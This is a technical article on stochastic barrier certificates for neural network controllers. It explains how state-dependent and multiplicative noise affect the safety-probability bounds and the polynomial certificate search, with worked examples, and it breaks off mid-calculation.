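# State-dependent and multiplicative noise in stochastic barrier certificates for neural network controllers

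## Noise that depends on the state, and what a barrier certificate proves

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a machine, such as a drone, car or robot arm, using the machine's measured state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. At each time step the network computes a control input u = π(x), and the physics of the machine then produces the next state, x⁺. The controller and the machine together form a neural feedback loop. The machine doesn't move exactly as its model predicts, because wind, friction and imperfect motors add randomness to each step, so "safe" can only mean safe with some probability. A stochastic barrier certificate is a function of the state that proves a lower bound on that probability, such as 95 per cent over the next hundred steps.

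A proof of this kind assumes a model of the noise. The usual model is the simplest, a random push with the same distribution wherever the machine is and whatever it is doing. But many real disturbances grow with speed or motor effort. The theory of barrier certificates has allowed for such noise since the 1960s, but much of the work on neural network controllers has not used that generality.

### How noise enters the loop

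Let w be random noise drawn independently at each step, and let f(x, u) be the next state the machine would reach without noise. The ways w can enter the dynamics go by four names.

| Noise | Next state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x⁺ = f(x, u) + w | A vibration of constant strength |
| State-dependent | x⁺ = f(x, u) + G(x, u)w | Gusts whose push depends on speed and heading |
| Multiplicative | x⁺ = f(x, u) + s·x·w | A price that moves by a random percentage |
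| Control-dependent | x⁺ = f(x, u) + s·u·w | A motor whose thrust is off by a random percentage |

The second row includes all the others as special cases. The noise matrix G sets the size and direction of the random push. The noise is additive if G is constant, and multiplicative if G is proportional to the state or the control input, with constant of proportionality s. The motor in the last row therefore has noise that is both multiplicative and control-dependent. Since u = π(x) in a feedback loop, noise that depends on the control input also depends on the state through the network. Retraining the network then changes both the commands and the noise.

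The noise described so far acts directly on the motion. Sensor noise enters through the controller, which receives x + ν instead of x, where ν is the measurement error, and computes u = π(x + ν). *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) models the two separately in a flight simulator built for a 2.59-kilogram drone. Turbulence acts on the drone's body, while the satellite positioning has its own error of 0.7 metres in position and 0.15 metres per second in velocity. The sensor error still affects the drone's motion once the network acts on it. For small errors, the resulting push is roughly ν times the local slope of the network, which varies from state to state. So even a sensor error whose distribution is the same in every state can add state-dependent noise to the motion.

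### Drag in a gust

Air resistance gives the plainest example of noise that grows with the state. Drag is proportional to the square of the speed relative to the air, which a short derivation in NASA's *Velocity Effects* obtains from Newton's second law. Take a vehicle moving at speed v, and a gust of speed w blowing the same way. As long as v > w, the drag is

c(v − w)² = cv² − 2cvw + cw²,

where c collects the air density, the frontal area and the shape of the vehicle. The first term is the ordinary drag in still air. The second is the gust multiplied by the speed of the vehicle, and this is where the state dependence comes in. If the gusts have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the drag fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2cvσ.

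With c = 0.02, unit mass and σ = 2 m/s, the standard deviation of the acceleration is 0.4 m/s² at v = 5 m/s and 1.6 m/s² at v = 20 m/s. Quadrupling the speed in the same wind quadruples the standard deviation and multiplies the variance by 16.

The last term, cw², is small but never negative, so it raises the average drag by cσ², here 0.08. It also skews the distribution. At v = 5, a headwind gust of 4 metres per second raises the drag from 0.5 to 1.62, while an equal tailwind lowers it only to 0.02. For bell-shaped gusts, the skewness is about 1.1 at v = 5 and 0.3 at v = 20, so the noise is most lopsided at low speed, where it is also smallest. The term also adds a little variance at every speed, which lowers the ratio of the variances at v = 20 and v = 5 from 16 to about 14.9. A model that keeps only 2cvσ gets the size of the noise nearly right but misses its skewness. One can correct this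 within the general form x⁺ = f + Gw by moving the mean shift into f and treating w² − σ² as a second noise source beside w.

These numbers are not far from those of real drones. The horizontal drag coefficient in Al Tasim and Sun's simulator works out to c ≈ 0.023. Their drone is heavier than one kilogram, so its accelerations are a little under half of those above. They scale the turbulence with the mean wind, at an intensity between 0.08 and 0.25. At an intensity of 0.25, a mean wind of 8 metres per second gives σ = 2. They report that a wind disturbance that is negligible at 3 metres per second becomes dominant at 12.

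Other aerodynamic models produce different noise. *WAND* (2026), which trains a navigation policy for quadrotors in wind, uses a first-order model in which rotor drag is proportional to the relative airflow. With a fixed coefficient k, the drag is k(v − w) = kv − kw, so the gust term −kw doesn't grow with the drone's speed. The noise still isn't purely additive, because the model first projects the airflow onto the plane of the rotors. That plane tilts with the drone, so the direction of the noise depends on the state.

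Real gusts also break the assumption that w is independent at every step. *Investigating the Performance of EKF, UKF, and PF for Quadrotor Position Estimation* (2025) models hurricane winds with a version of the standard von Kármán turbulence model that passes white noise through a second-order differential equation for each wind direction, so gust speeds are correlated over time. The usual remedy is to add that equation's variables to the state. The gust speed then becomes part of x, the drag formula becomes part of f, and the noise is additive again, as long as the turbulence intensity stays constant. This adds two dimensions for each wind direction, which is a serious drawback because the computation most methods require grows steeply with dimension.

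### The certificate and its bound

A barrier certificate is a function B that is nowhere negative and gives every state a kind of danger score. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, a software toolbox for computing such functions, state the conditions in their common form. There must be two numbers η and β, neither of them negative, such that

- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
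- B(x) ≤ η at every initial state,
- E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state.

The third line, the expected-growth condition, requires that from any safe state, the average score after one step exceed the present score by at most β. If all three conditions hold, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least 1 − (η + Nβ). The noise appears only in the third condition, so changing from additive to state-dependent noise affects only that condition.

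In the simplest case, β = 0, the score is a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. If the gambler starts with one cent, can't go into debt, and leaves on reaching a dollar, the chance of reaching the dollar is at most one in a hundred. Otherwise the gambler's average fortune at the end would be above one cent, which is impossible in such a game. The cent corresponds to η and the dollar to 1, since B is at least 1 on unsafe states, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most η. When β is above zero, the expected fortune can rise by up to β in each round, so the bound over N rounds becomes η + Nβ.

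In a small example, the state x is a single number that is safe when |x| < 1 and starts with |x| ≤ 0.1. It updates as x⁺ = x + u + w, where w has mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and a simple controller, u = −0.1x, stands in for the network. The function B(x) = x² is at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most η = 0.01 on the initial ones. After one step its expected value is (0.9x)² + 0.05² = 0.81x² + 0.0025, which is at most x² + 0.0025, so β = 0.0025 works. For 100 steps, the certificate proves that the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.25) = 0.74. For 400 steps, the formula gives −0.01, which is a vacuous bound.

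Now let the noise be multiplicative, with a standard deviation of 0.05|x|, so that it shrinks to zero as the state approaches the origin. In the safe set it is never stronger than before. The expected score becomes 0.81x² + 0.0025x² = 0.8125x², which is below x² everywhere except at the origin, where both are zero. So β = 0, and the same B proves a safety probability of 0.99 for any number of steps.

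The figure 0.74 is a valid but very loose lower bound on the probability that the first system, with additive noise, stays safe for 100 steps. The system's state settles into a distribution around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the edge of the safe set is more than eight standard deviations away and a failure within 100 steps is extremely unlikely. Some of the slack comes from discarding the factor 0.81. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, keep this factor by using the condition E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β with α ≥ 1. Their formula raises the bound to 0.77 at 100 steps and gives 0.36 at 400 steps, where the simpler bound is vacuous. They state the result for noise of the form σ(x)ξ, where the noise matrix σ(x) may vary with the state.

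### Where the method came from

The method included state-dependent noise from the beginning. In the 1960s the mathematician Harold Kushner extended Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system without noise settles down, to systems with noise. Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, bounded the probability that a function of the state exceeds a given level within a given time, in both discrete and continuous time. His report from the same years, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, lets the noise matrix depend on both the state and the control input. Its first worked example has noise proportional to one of the state variables, and its second has noise of constant size. Constant noise is the harder case, because the state can converge to the origin in the first example, while in the second Kushner can only steer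 it into a region around the origin.

Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas turned this into a method for safety verification in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), followed by a journal version, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). Their contribution was largely computational. For polynomial systems, a computer can search for B by convex optimization, which it can do reliably, and minimize the failure bound in the same run. In his thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, which includes this work, Prajna (2005) calls it the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. The method's noise matrix, g(x), can vary with the state.

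Prajna required β = 0 to obtain a bound that holds for all time. This requirement is often too strict. If the noise never vanishes inside a bounded safe set, it will eventually push the state out, so no useful certificate for all time can exist. The literature instead uses a c-martingale, a process whose expected value may rise by up to a constant at each step, which gives a bound over a finite number of steps. The allowance β in the expected-growth condition is this constant. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) traces this idea, too, back to Kushner, and *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) applies it in discrete time.

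Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, prove the finite-time bound differently. Dynamic programming gives the exact probability of failure by working backwards from the last step, but it takes too much computation for systems with many dimensions. They show that B, plus an allowance for the remaining steps, is an upper bound on that exact probability at every step. The proof uses only the transition kernel, which gives the probability distribution of the next state for each present state, so it covers additive noise as a special case.

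### Continuous time and the generator

Prajna and Kushner (in his report) worked mainly in continuous time, where the state follows a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f(x, u) dt + G(x, u) dW.

Here f is a rate of change rather than a next state, and W is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of a continuous random jitter. There is no next step over which to take an average, so the generator takes the place of expected growth. It is the expected rate of change of B along the noisy system:

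AB = ∇B · f + ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B).

The first term is the gradient of B, its slope in each direction, multiplied by the velocity of the system. It gives the rate at which the score would change without noise. When there is no noise, the generator reduces to this term, which is the ordinary time derivative, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes in its entry on stochastic Lyapunov functions.

The second term is the effect of the noise. GGᵀ is the covariance of the noise per unit of time, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction and how the directions vary together. ∇²B is the matrix of second derivatives of B, which describes its curvature. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the product of the two matrices. A random push is as likely to go one way as the other, so on a straight slope the gains and losses cancel on average. Where B curves upwards, as in a bowl, a push up the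 side raises the score more than the opposite push lowers it, so the average score rises. Noise therefore raises the average most where it is strong and B curves sharply upwards. When the noise depends on the state, the designer has some room to choose a B whose sharp curvature lies where the noise is weak.

The requirement that AB ≤ β at every safe state now replaces the expected-growth condition. The failure probability up to time T is then at most η + βT, one of the bounds in the continuous-time paper *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo et al., 2019).

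*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) includes two test systems with different kinds of noise. One is a pendulum under a neural network controller, with noise of constant strength σ on its angular velocity alone, so the second term is ½σ² times the second derivative of B with respect to angular velocity. The other is a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of multiplicative noise in finance, with noise matrix 0.2·diag(x₁, x₂). With its control off and B = x₁² + x₂², the first term is −B and the second is +0.04B, so AB = −0.96B, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. If the noise were instead a constant 0.2 in each direction, the second term would be 0.08, and AB would be positive within about 0.28 of the origin. A stronger pull toward the origin would shrink this region but not eliminate it.

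### What a neural network does to the expectation

In every example so far where the expected growth had a short formula, f, G and B were polynomials. Santoyo and colleagues rely on this in discrete time. If the dynamics, the controller, the noise matrix and the certificate are all polynomial, then B(x⁺) expands into powers of the noise. Taking the expectation given x replaces each power with a known number, which is zero for odd powers of a zero-mean Gaussian variable and a simple product for even powers. The result is a polynomial in x, and convex optimization can check its sign over the whole safe set at once.

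This no longer works when the controller in the one-dimensional example is a neural network. With u = π(x), additive noise and B = x², the expected score is (x + π(x))² + 0.0025. Running the network once gives this value at any single state. But the expected-growth condition has to hold at all of the infinitely many safe states, and π is a long composition of weighted sums and nonlinear functions with no useful formula in x. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) handles this by dividing the safe set into regions and replacing the network in each region with two linear functions that enclose it.

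The problem is harder still when B is also a neural network. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* uses such certificates, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the certificate and the controller together. In discrete time, E[B(x⁺) | x] is then the integral of a network over the noise distribution, and this integral generally has no closed form, even at a single state. In continuous time there is no such integral, but the generator requires second derivatives of B. A network built from the common ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and do not exist at the creases between pieces.

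State-dependent noise adds a difficulty because the controller can change the spread of the next state's distribution as well as its centre, whereas under additive noise it changes only the centre. Suppose the actuator in the small example has a random error proportional to the command, so that x⁺ = x + u(1 + s·w), with w now scaled to unit variance. The expected score becomes (x + π(x))² + s²π(x)², where the first term comes from the centre and the second from the spread. The network's output appears in both, so a larger command that reduces the first term increases the second.

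## What the safety proof requires of the noise

The proof that turns the expected-growth condition into a safety probability doesn't depend on how the noise produces the average next score, so the theorem holds unchanged for state-dependent noise. But a particular function B may no longer satisfy the condition. A certificate computed for additive noise may therefore give the same guarantee under state-dependent noise, or no guarantee.

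### The proof, line by line

Suppose B satisfies the three conditions with constants η and β, and the system starts at an initial state x₀. By the theorem, the system reaches an unsafe state within N steps with probability at most η + Nβ.

1. Follow the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and freeze the system at the first unsafe state it reaches. The expected-growth condition covers only safe states, and whatever happens after a failure is irrelevant.
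2. Define W_k = B(x_k) + (N − k)β. This is the score after k steps plus an allowance of β for each step still to come. Neither term is ever negative.
3. Compare W at successive steps. If x_k is safe, the average of B(x_{k+1}) is at most B(x_k) + β, while the allowance shrinks by β, so the average of W_{k+1} is at most W_k. If the system is already frozen, B stays the same and the allowance shrinks. Either way, W is a supermartingale.
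4. Apply Ville's inequality, the general form of Kushner's gambler argument. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at W₀ reaches 1 with probability at most W₀, which here is B(x₀) + Nβ, and so at most η + Nβ.
5. At an unsafe state B is at least 1, so W is too. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore no larger than the probability that W reaches 1.

The noise appears only in step 3, in the average of B(x_{k+1}) given x_k. That average is the integral of B over the transition kernel at x_k, and the kernel may be a different distribution at every state. The proof requires the average to be finite and the next state to depend on the past only through the present state. The second condition holds whenever w is drawn afresh at each step. The noise needn't be Gaussian, symmetric, bounded or zero-mean. The successive disturbances G(x)w needn't be independent of one another either,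 and under state-dependent noise they usually aren't, because each one affects the state, which sets the scale of the next.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give a full proof of this kind for additive noise. They assume that the noise has the same distribution at every step, but use this assumption only once, to replace the average given the whole past with the average given the present state. That step is also valid for state-dependent noise. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, state the theorem more generally for x⁺ = f(x, w), where the noise w can enter in any way.

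### One barrier under several kinds of noise

Take the system x⁺ = 0.9x + σ(x)w, where w is a standard normal variable and σ(x)² = s₀² + s₁²x². The constant part of the noise, s₀ = 0.1, acts everywhere, and the part governed by s₁ grows with the state. The system starts at 0 and has to keep |x| below 10 for 100 steps. With B(x) = x²/100, the average score after one step is

E[B(x⁺) | x] = (0.81 + s₁²)B(x) + 0.0001.

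The pull toward the origin multiplies the score by 0.81, and the multiplicative part of the noise adds back s₁² times the original score. Since the system starts at 0, η = 0 and the proved safety probability is 1 − 100β.

| Noise | Average next score | Smallest β | Proved safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ = 0 (additive) | 0.81B + 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| s₁ = 0.3 | 0.90B + 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
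| s₁ = 0.5 | 1.06B + 0.0001 | 0.0601 | vacuous |

With s₁ = 0.3, the noise at the edge of the safe set has a standard deviation of about 3, thirty times its value at the origin, and the guarantee is still 99 per cent because the pull at the edge is strong enough to offset the extra noise. This holds until s₁² exceeds 0.19, at s₁ = 0.436. Beyond that point, the smallest workable β depends on conditions at the edge and rises fast. The guarantee falls from 99 per cent at s₁ = 0.436 to nothing at s₁ = 0.447, an increase in s₁ of less than 3 per cent.

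The system itself doesn't change that abruptly. For s₁ = 0.5, the square can be replaced by a lower power, as in B(x) = (|x|/10)^1.5. Far from the origin, this B falls by at least 1.5 per cent per step on average. Its largest expected growth is about 0.00086, at the origin, so the proved safety probability is 0.91. The lower power gives less weight to rare, very large pushes. A higher power, such as x⁴, gives them more weight and already fails at s₁ = 0.3. So when the noise is multiplicative, a vacuous bound for B = x²/100 is little evidence that the system is dangerous.

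### Replacing the noise by its worst case

Worst-case additive substitution lets someone use software that accepts only additive noise, by finding the largest noise anywhere in the safe set and assuming it everywhere. For s₁ = 0.3, the largest variance is 0.01 + 0.09 × 100 = 9.01, and the average next score becomes 0.81B + 0.0901. β must then be 0.0901, and the formula gives 1 − 9.01 = −8.01, a vacuous bound for a system that the same B certified at 99 per cent.

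The substitution doesn't change the noise at the edge of the safe set, where it is already that strong. At the origin, however, it multiplies the noise variance by 901, and the real system spends nearly all its time close to the origin. The resulting bound is vacuous because it describes the substituted system, which spreads out to a standard deviation of about 6.9 and almost always leaves the safe set within 100 steps. A better choice of B therefore wouldn't make the bound useful.

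Reach-avoid certificates have the same problem. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) defines one for loops with a learned controller and dynamics f(x, u, ω), in which the noise ω can enter anywhere. The function V is at most 1 on initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe ones, and its expected value must fall by a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the target. With probability at least p, the system then reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state. The proof again stops the process and applies Ville's inequality. The fixed decrease also guarantees that the process can't continue forever without reaching either outcome.

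In the example with s₁ = 0.3, let V = x². The average of V falls by 0.1x² − 0.01 per step, so it decreases wherever |x| is above 0.32. This proves, with p = 0.99, that the system reaches |x| ≤ 0.5 from any start with |x| ≤ 1 before it reaches |x| = 10. (The paper assumes a bounded state space, but the argument works without that assumption.) Under the worst-case noise, the average of V falls only where |x| is above 6.9, so this V cannot prove that the system reaches a target as small as |x| ≤ 0.5.

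### When the substitution is unsound

The substitution can be invalid as well as wasteful, depending on the shape of B, because more noise doesn't always raise the average score.

If B is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl, the substitution is valid for any noise with mean zero. Let m be the mean of the next state, σ the true noise level and σ̄ the larger one assumed in its place, and write t = σ/σ̄. The true next state m + σw lies a fraction t of the way from m to m + σ̄w. By convexity,

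B(m + σw) ≤ (1 − t)B(m) + tB(m + σ̄w).

We now take averages on both sides. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so B(m) ≤ E[B(m + σ̄w)]. Substituting this bound for B(m) gives E[B(m + σw)] ≤ E[B(m + σ̄w)]. If the noise has a nonzero mean, we must first move that mean into f, because otherwise scaling the noise would also shift the centre.

The argument fails for a score that levels off, such as B(x) = min(1, x²/R²). If the next state has mean R, its score is exactly 1 without noise. Noise lowers the average score below 1 because it can push the state inward, where the score is lower, but can't raise the score above 1 by pushing the state outward. The average is about 0.92 when the standard deviation is R/10 and about 0.81 when it is 3R/10.

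This can produce a false certificate. Let R = 10 and x⁺ = 1.1x + σ(x)w, where σ is 3 in the middle of the safe set and zero where |x| is above 9. From x = 9.1, the real system moves to 10.01 and is certain to fail at the first step. If we assume σ = 3 everywhere, the expected-growth condition holds with β ≈ 0.124. The initial score is 0.828, so the theorem seems to prove a one-step safety probability of nearly 5 per cent, when the true figure is zero.

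The example is contrived, but functions that level off are common. The exact probability of failure, which is the tightest certificate possible, equals 1 throughout the unsafe set and so levels off at its boundary. A neural network trained as a barrier has no reason to be convex unless its designer builds that in. For such functions, the worst-case noise belongs in an upper bound on the average rather than in the average itself. If the upward curvature of B is nowhere above λ, a second-order expansion around m gives

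E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(m) + ½λ tr(GGᵀ).

The right-hand side never decreases as the noise grows, so substituting the largest noise is safe. Cosner and colleagues use an inequality of this form for additive noise, where the last term is a constant. Under state-dependent noise, that term is a function of x, and a verifier can use the function directly instead of substituting the largest noise.

In several dimensions, we compare the noise at x with its larger replacement through their covariance matrices, Σ(x) = G(x)G(x)ᵀ and Σ̄. For Gaussian noise and convex B, the substitution is valid if Σ̄ − Σ(x) is positive semidefinite at every safe state, meaning the replacement has at least as much variance in every direction. The replacement is then the true noise plus independent extra noise, and Jensen's inequality applies to the extra noise. A larger total variance isn't enough. For example, replacing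 variances of 4 and 0 along two axes with 3 and 3 raises the total from 4 to 6 but lowers the average of x₁². For non-Gaussian noise, the matrix condition is enough when B is quadratic, because the average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and covariance, but it isn't enough for every convex B.

Meeting this condition overstates the noise when its direction changes, even if its total variance stays constant. Suppose gusts push a vehicle with standard deviation 2 along its heading and 0.2 across it, and the vehicle can face any direction in the plane. The total variance is 4.04 at every heading. The replacement has to allow a variance of 4 in every direction, so its total is 8. If B curves equally in every direction, the replacement noise contributes about twice as much to the expected growth of B as the real noise does.

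### Letting the allowance vary

Even when the calculation uses the true noise, a single β for the whole safe set can make the bound much looser than necessary. For s₁ = 0.5 and B = x²/100, the expected growth is 0.06B + 0.0001, which is 0.0001 at the origin, 0.0007 at |x| = 1 and 0.0601 at the edge. The formula η + Nβ uses the edge value for all 100 steps, although the system starts at the origin and may never come near the edge. With additive noise, the expected growth in this example is largest at the origin, where the state spends most of its time, so using the largest value for every step is about right.

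One remedy is the contractive condition of Santoyo and colleagues, here with a in place of their 1/α:

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ aB(x) + β, with a < 1.

If β ≤ 1 − a, the average score falls from any state where the score is 1 or more, and the safety probability is at least (1 − η)(1 − β)^N. Each step now reduces this bound by a fraction β of its current value instead of by a fixed β. If β > 1 − a, the failure probability is at most ηa^N + β(1 − a^N)/(1 − a).

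For s₁ = 0.3, the contractive condition holds with a = 0.9. At 100 steps, the resulting bound barely improves on the simple one, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰ is still 0.99. At 10,000 steps, the simple bound is vacuous and the contractive one gives 0.37. The contractive bound doesn't depend on a once a ≤ 1 − β, so the additive case, with its stronger contraction of a = 0.81, gets the same bound.

Chen and colleagues trace this waste to the unsafe states. In their dynamic programming proof, the certificate must be at least the exact failure probability at every step, and on unsafe states that probability is 1. The older conditions guarantee this by requiring β ≥ 1 − a, a restriction on the two constants alone. With k steps left, the certificate's value at an unsafe state x is a^k B(x) + β(1 + a + … + a^(k−1)). This value is monotone in k, so it only needs to be checked at k = 0, where B(x) ≥ 1 already ensures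 it is at least 1, and at k = N. Their new condition replaces the restriction on β and a with the check at k = N.

The old and new conditions were compared on two examples. In the first, x⁺ = (w − 0.5)x with w uniform between −1 and 1, so the noise is purely multiplicative. The system starts at −0.9, has to stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps, and fails with probability 0.232. At their best settings, the old conditions give an upper bound of 0.590 and the new ones 0.589, both more than twice the true value. The new conditions are less sensitive to the choice of a. With a about 1 per cent below 1, the old bound worsens to 0.743 and the new one only to 0.592. In the second example, a random walk with additive noise, the old and new bounds agree. One example of each kind is not enough to attribute the difference to the type of noise.

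For growing noise, the more useful part of their theorem is that it allows a to exceed 1, as an earlier result by Bai Xue also did. For s₁ = 0.5, one can then use a = 1.06 and β = 0.0001 with the same B. The failure bound is 0.0001 × (1.06¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.06, or 0.56, so the previously vacuous bound now gives a safety probability of 0.44. That is well below the 0.91 from the power 1.5, and it depends on starting near the origin, because 1.06¹⁰⁰ multiplies the initial score by 339. A start beyond |x| = 0.36 makes the bound vacuous again. However, |x|^1.5 isn't a polynomial, so a search over polynomials would never find it.

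The allowance can also vary with time. Mazouz and colleagues use a separate function B(x, i) for each number i of steps remaining and require

E[B(x⁺, i − 1) | x] ≤ B(x, i) + β_i.

The failure probability is then at most η + β₁ + … + β_N, where η now bounds B(x, N) on the initial states. Cosner and colleagues note that Kushner's original theorem already allowed the constants to vary between steps. The improvement comes from varying the function as well. The calculation with a = 1.06 is the special case B(x, i) = 1.06^i x²/100.

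In the tests by Mazouz and colleagues, time-varying polynomials have a large advantage over a single polynomial. For the unstable system x⁺ = 1.05x + w over 20 steps, a single polynomial of degree 30 proves a safety probability of 0.82 in 149 seconds, while time-varying polynomials of degree 6 prove 0.90 in 7 seconds. For a four-dimensional car model over 10 steps, a single polynomial proves 0.12 and time-varying polynomials prove 0.87. All the test systems have additive noise, so the tests don't measure how much the method gains when the noise varies with the state.

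A low bound from any of these methods could mean that the system is dangerous or that the certificate is poor. An upper bound on the safety probability can settle which. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives one by reversing the inequalities in the dynamic programming argument. Its conditions allow nonconstant polynomials under Gaussian noise, the usual case, where earlier conditions for an upper bound ruled them out. The earlier conditions required a function that is bounded over every state the system could reach in one step, but Gaussian noise can carry the system arbitrarily far, and no polynomial except a constant is bounded over an unbounded region.

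### When a good certificate must exist

With time-varying functions, the exact failure probability is a certificate with every β_i equal to zero, so in principle the method can give an exact bound under any kind of noise. But this function may have jumps. Where there is no noise, one state can leave the safe set at the next step while a neighbouring state stays inside. Noise smooths out such jumps. Polynomials and most neural networks are continuous, so whether they can closely approximate the exact failure probability depends on the noise.

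*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) makes this precise for systems that have to reach a target, with no time limit. If the true probability exceeds the required one at every initial state, a polynomial certificate exists, provided that the safe set is bounded and one step can't carry the system arbitrarily far. The transition kernels must also give any region of very small volume a very small probability of containing the next state, uniformly over the safe states outside the target. Noise of the form G(x)w meets this last condition if w has a bounded probability density and the matrices G(x) are invertible, with inverses that stay bounded. The proof relies on polynomials being able to approximate any continuous function, so it gives no upper bound on the certificate's degree.

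One-dimensional multiplicative noise can satisfy the condition even though it vanishes at the origin, as long as the target surrounds the origin, because the condition applies only outside the target. A vehicle whose noise acts only on its velocity generally fails the condition. In a simple discrete-time model, the present position and velocity determine the next position exactly, so all possible next states lie on a line, which has no area. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) has a comparable result for continuous time, assuming the noise is active in every direction at every state. These requirements do not affect the validity of a certificate that has already been found.

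## Polynomial and exponential barriers: moments and heavy tails

Most methods for finding a barrier certificate fix a family of functions and search it by computer for the best one. Polynomials are the usual family, and exponentials of quadratics are the main alternative. Both have exact formulas for the expected score under Gaussian noise, even when the noise depends on the state. But multiplicative noise makes very large states far more likely than additive noise does, and steep functions give those states the most weight. As a result, the functions that give the strongest guarantees under additive noise can be the first to fail under multiplicative noise.

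### How a computer searches for a polynomial

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative. To test for this, a computer looks for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that p(x) = zᵀQz, where z lists the monomials (1, x, x² and so on) up to half the degree of p. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. For the expected-growth condition, the computer requires that

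B(x) + β − E[B(x⁺) | x] − λ(x)s(x)

be a sum of squares. Here s is a polynomial that is nonnegative on the safe set, and λ is another sum of squares, which the computer chooses. On the safe set λs is nonnegative, so the expected-growth condition must hold there.

Take x⁺ = f(x) + G(x)w in one dimension, with B(x) = x⁴. The first four moments of a standard normal w (the averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴) are 0, 1, 0 and 3, so

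E[B(x⁺) | x] = f⁴ + 6f²G² + 3G⁴.

This is a polynomial in x whenever f and G are, so the method works as before, but Santoyo and colleagues keep G constant in all their case studies.

The noise needn't be Gaussian, but a barrier of degree d requires the first d moments of w to be finite. If w² appears in the dynamics, as in the drag formula, the barrier requires the first 2d moments to be finite.

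Even G needn't always be a polynomial. If σ(x)² = s₀² + s₁²x², then σ is not a polynomial, but the odd moments of w are zero, so the expectation contains only even powers of σ, which are polynomials in x. In several dimensions, Gaussian noise affects the distribution of the next state only through its covariance GGᵀ, so it is enough for the entries of GGᵀ to be polynomials.

### What the degree costs

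If B has degree d, its expected value has degree at most d times the larger of the degrees of f and G. The noise raises this limit, and with it the amount of computation, only when G has a higher degree than f. Multiplicative noise has a G of degree 1, so it raises the limit only if f is constant.

With n state variables and total degree D, the matrix Q has (n + D/2)!/(n!(D/2)!) rows. For four state variables and a barrier of degree 4, that is 15 rows if f and G are linear, 70 if the larger of their degrees is 2, and 210 if it is 3. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake concluded from their own attempts that this growth quickly makes the search infeasible in discrete time. Software has since improved, and the toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues handles barriers of degree 30 on some systems, while an older tool they tested fails beyond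 degree 12. Their toolbox accepts only additive Gaussian noise. They list non-additive noise as future work, although the restriction isn't mathematically necessary when G is polynomial.

The gain from raising the barrier's degree eventually levels off. In a one-dimensional example by Santoyo and colleagues, going from degree 12 to degree 14 does not reduce the control effort needed to prove a given level of safety. Their bounds can also be loose at high degrees. For a two-dimensional population model over two steps, a barrier of degree 8 bounds the failure probability by 0.069, compared with 0.006 in simulation. With three times the noise, the bound is 0.574 and the simulated probability is 0.118.

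If f or G is a neural network, the formula f⁴ + 6f²G² + 3G⁴ still gives the correct expected value at each state. But it is a polynomial in the network's outputs rather than in x, so the sum-of-squares test no longer applies directly. The common remedy is to bound the network between linear functions on small regions, and these bounds must then cover G as well as f. In four dimensions, this means bounding the ten distinct entries of the covariance matrix in addition to the four components of f. An upper bound on the noise, without a lower bound, is enough only if B is convex.

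Smooth functions such as sines can be approximated with less computation. Steinhardt and Tedrake replace them with third-order Taylor polynomials in their pendulum examples. The resulting certificate covers only the polynomial model, and extending it to the original system would require a bound on the approximation error.

### Why a higher degree can fail first

Take again the system x⁺ = 0.9x + σ(x)w with σ(x)² = 0.01 + s₁²x², which starts at 0 and has to keep |x| below 10 for 100 steps. Under additive noise (s₁ = 0), a barrier proportional to x² bounds the failure probability by 0.01, and one proportional to x⁴ bounds it by 0.00002. With s₁ = 0.3, the averages are

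E[(x⁺)² | x] = 0.90x² + 0.01,

E[(x⁺)⁴ | x] = 1.118x⁴ + 0.054x² + 0.0003.

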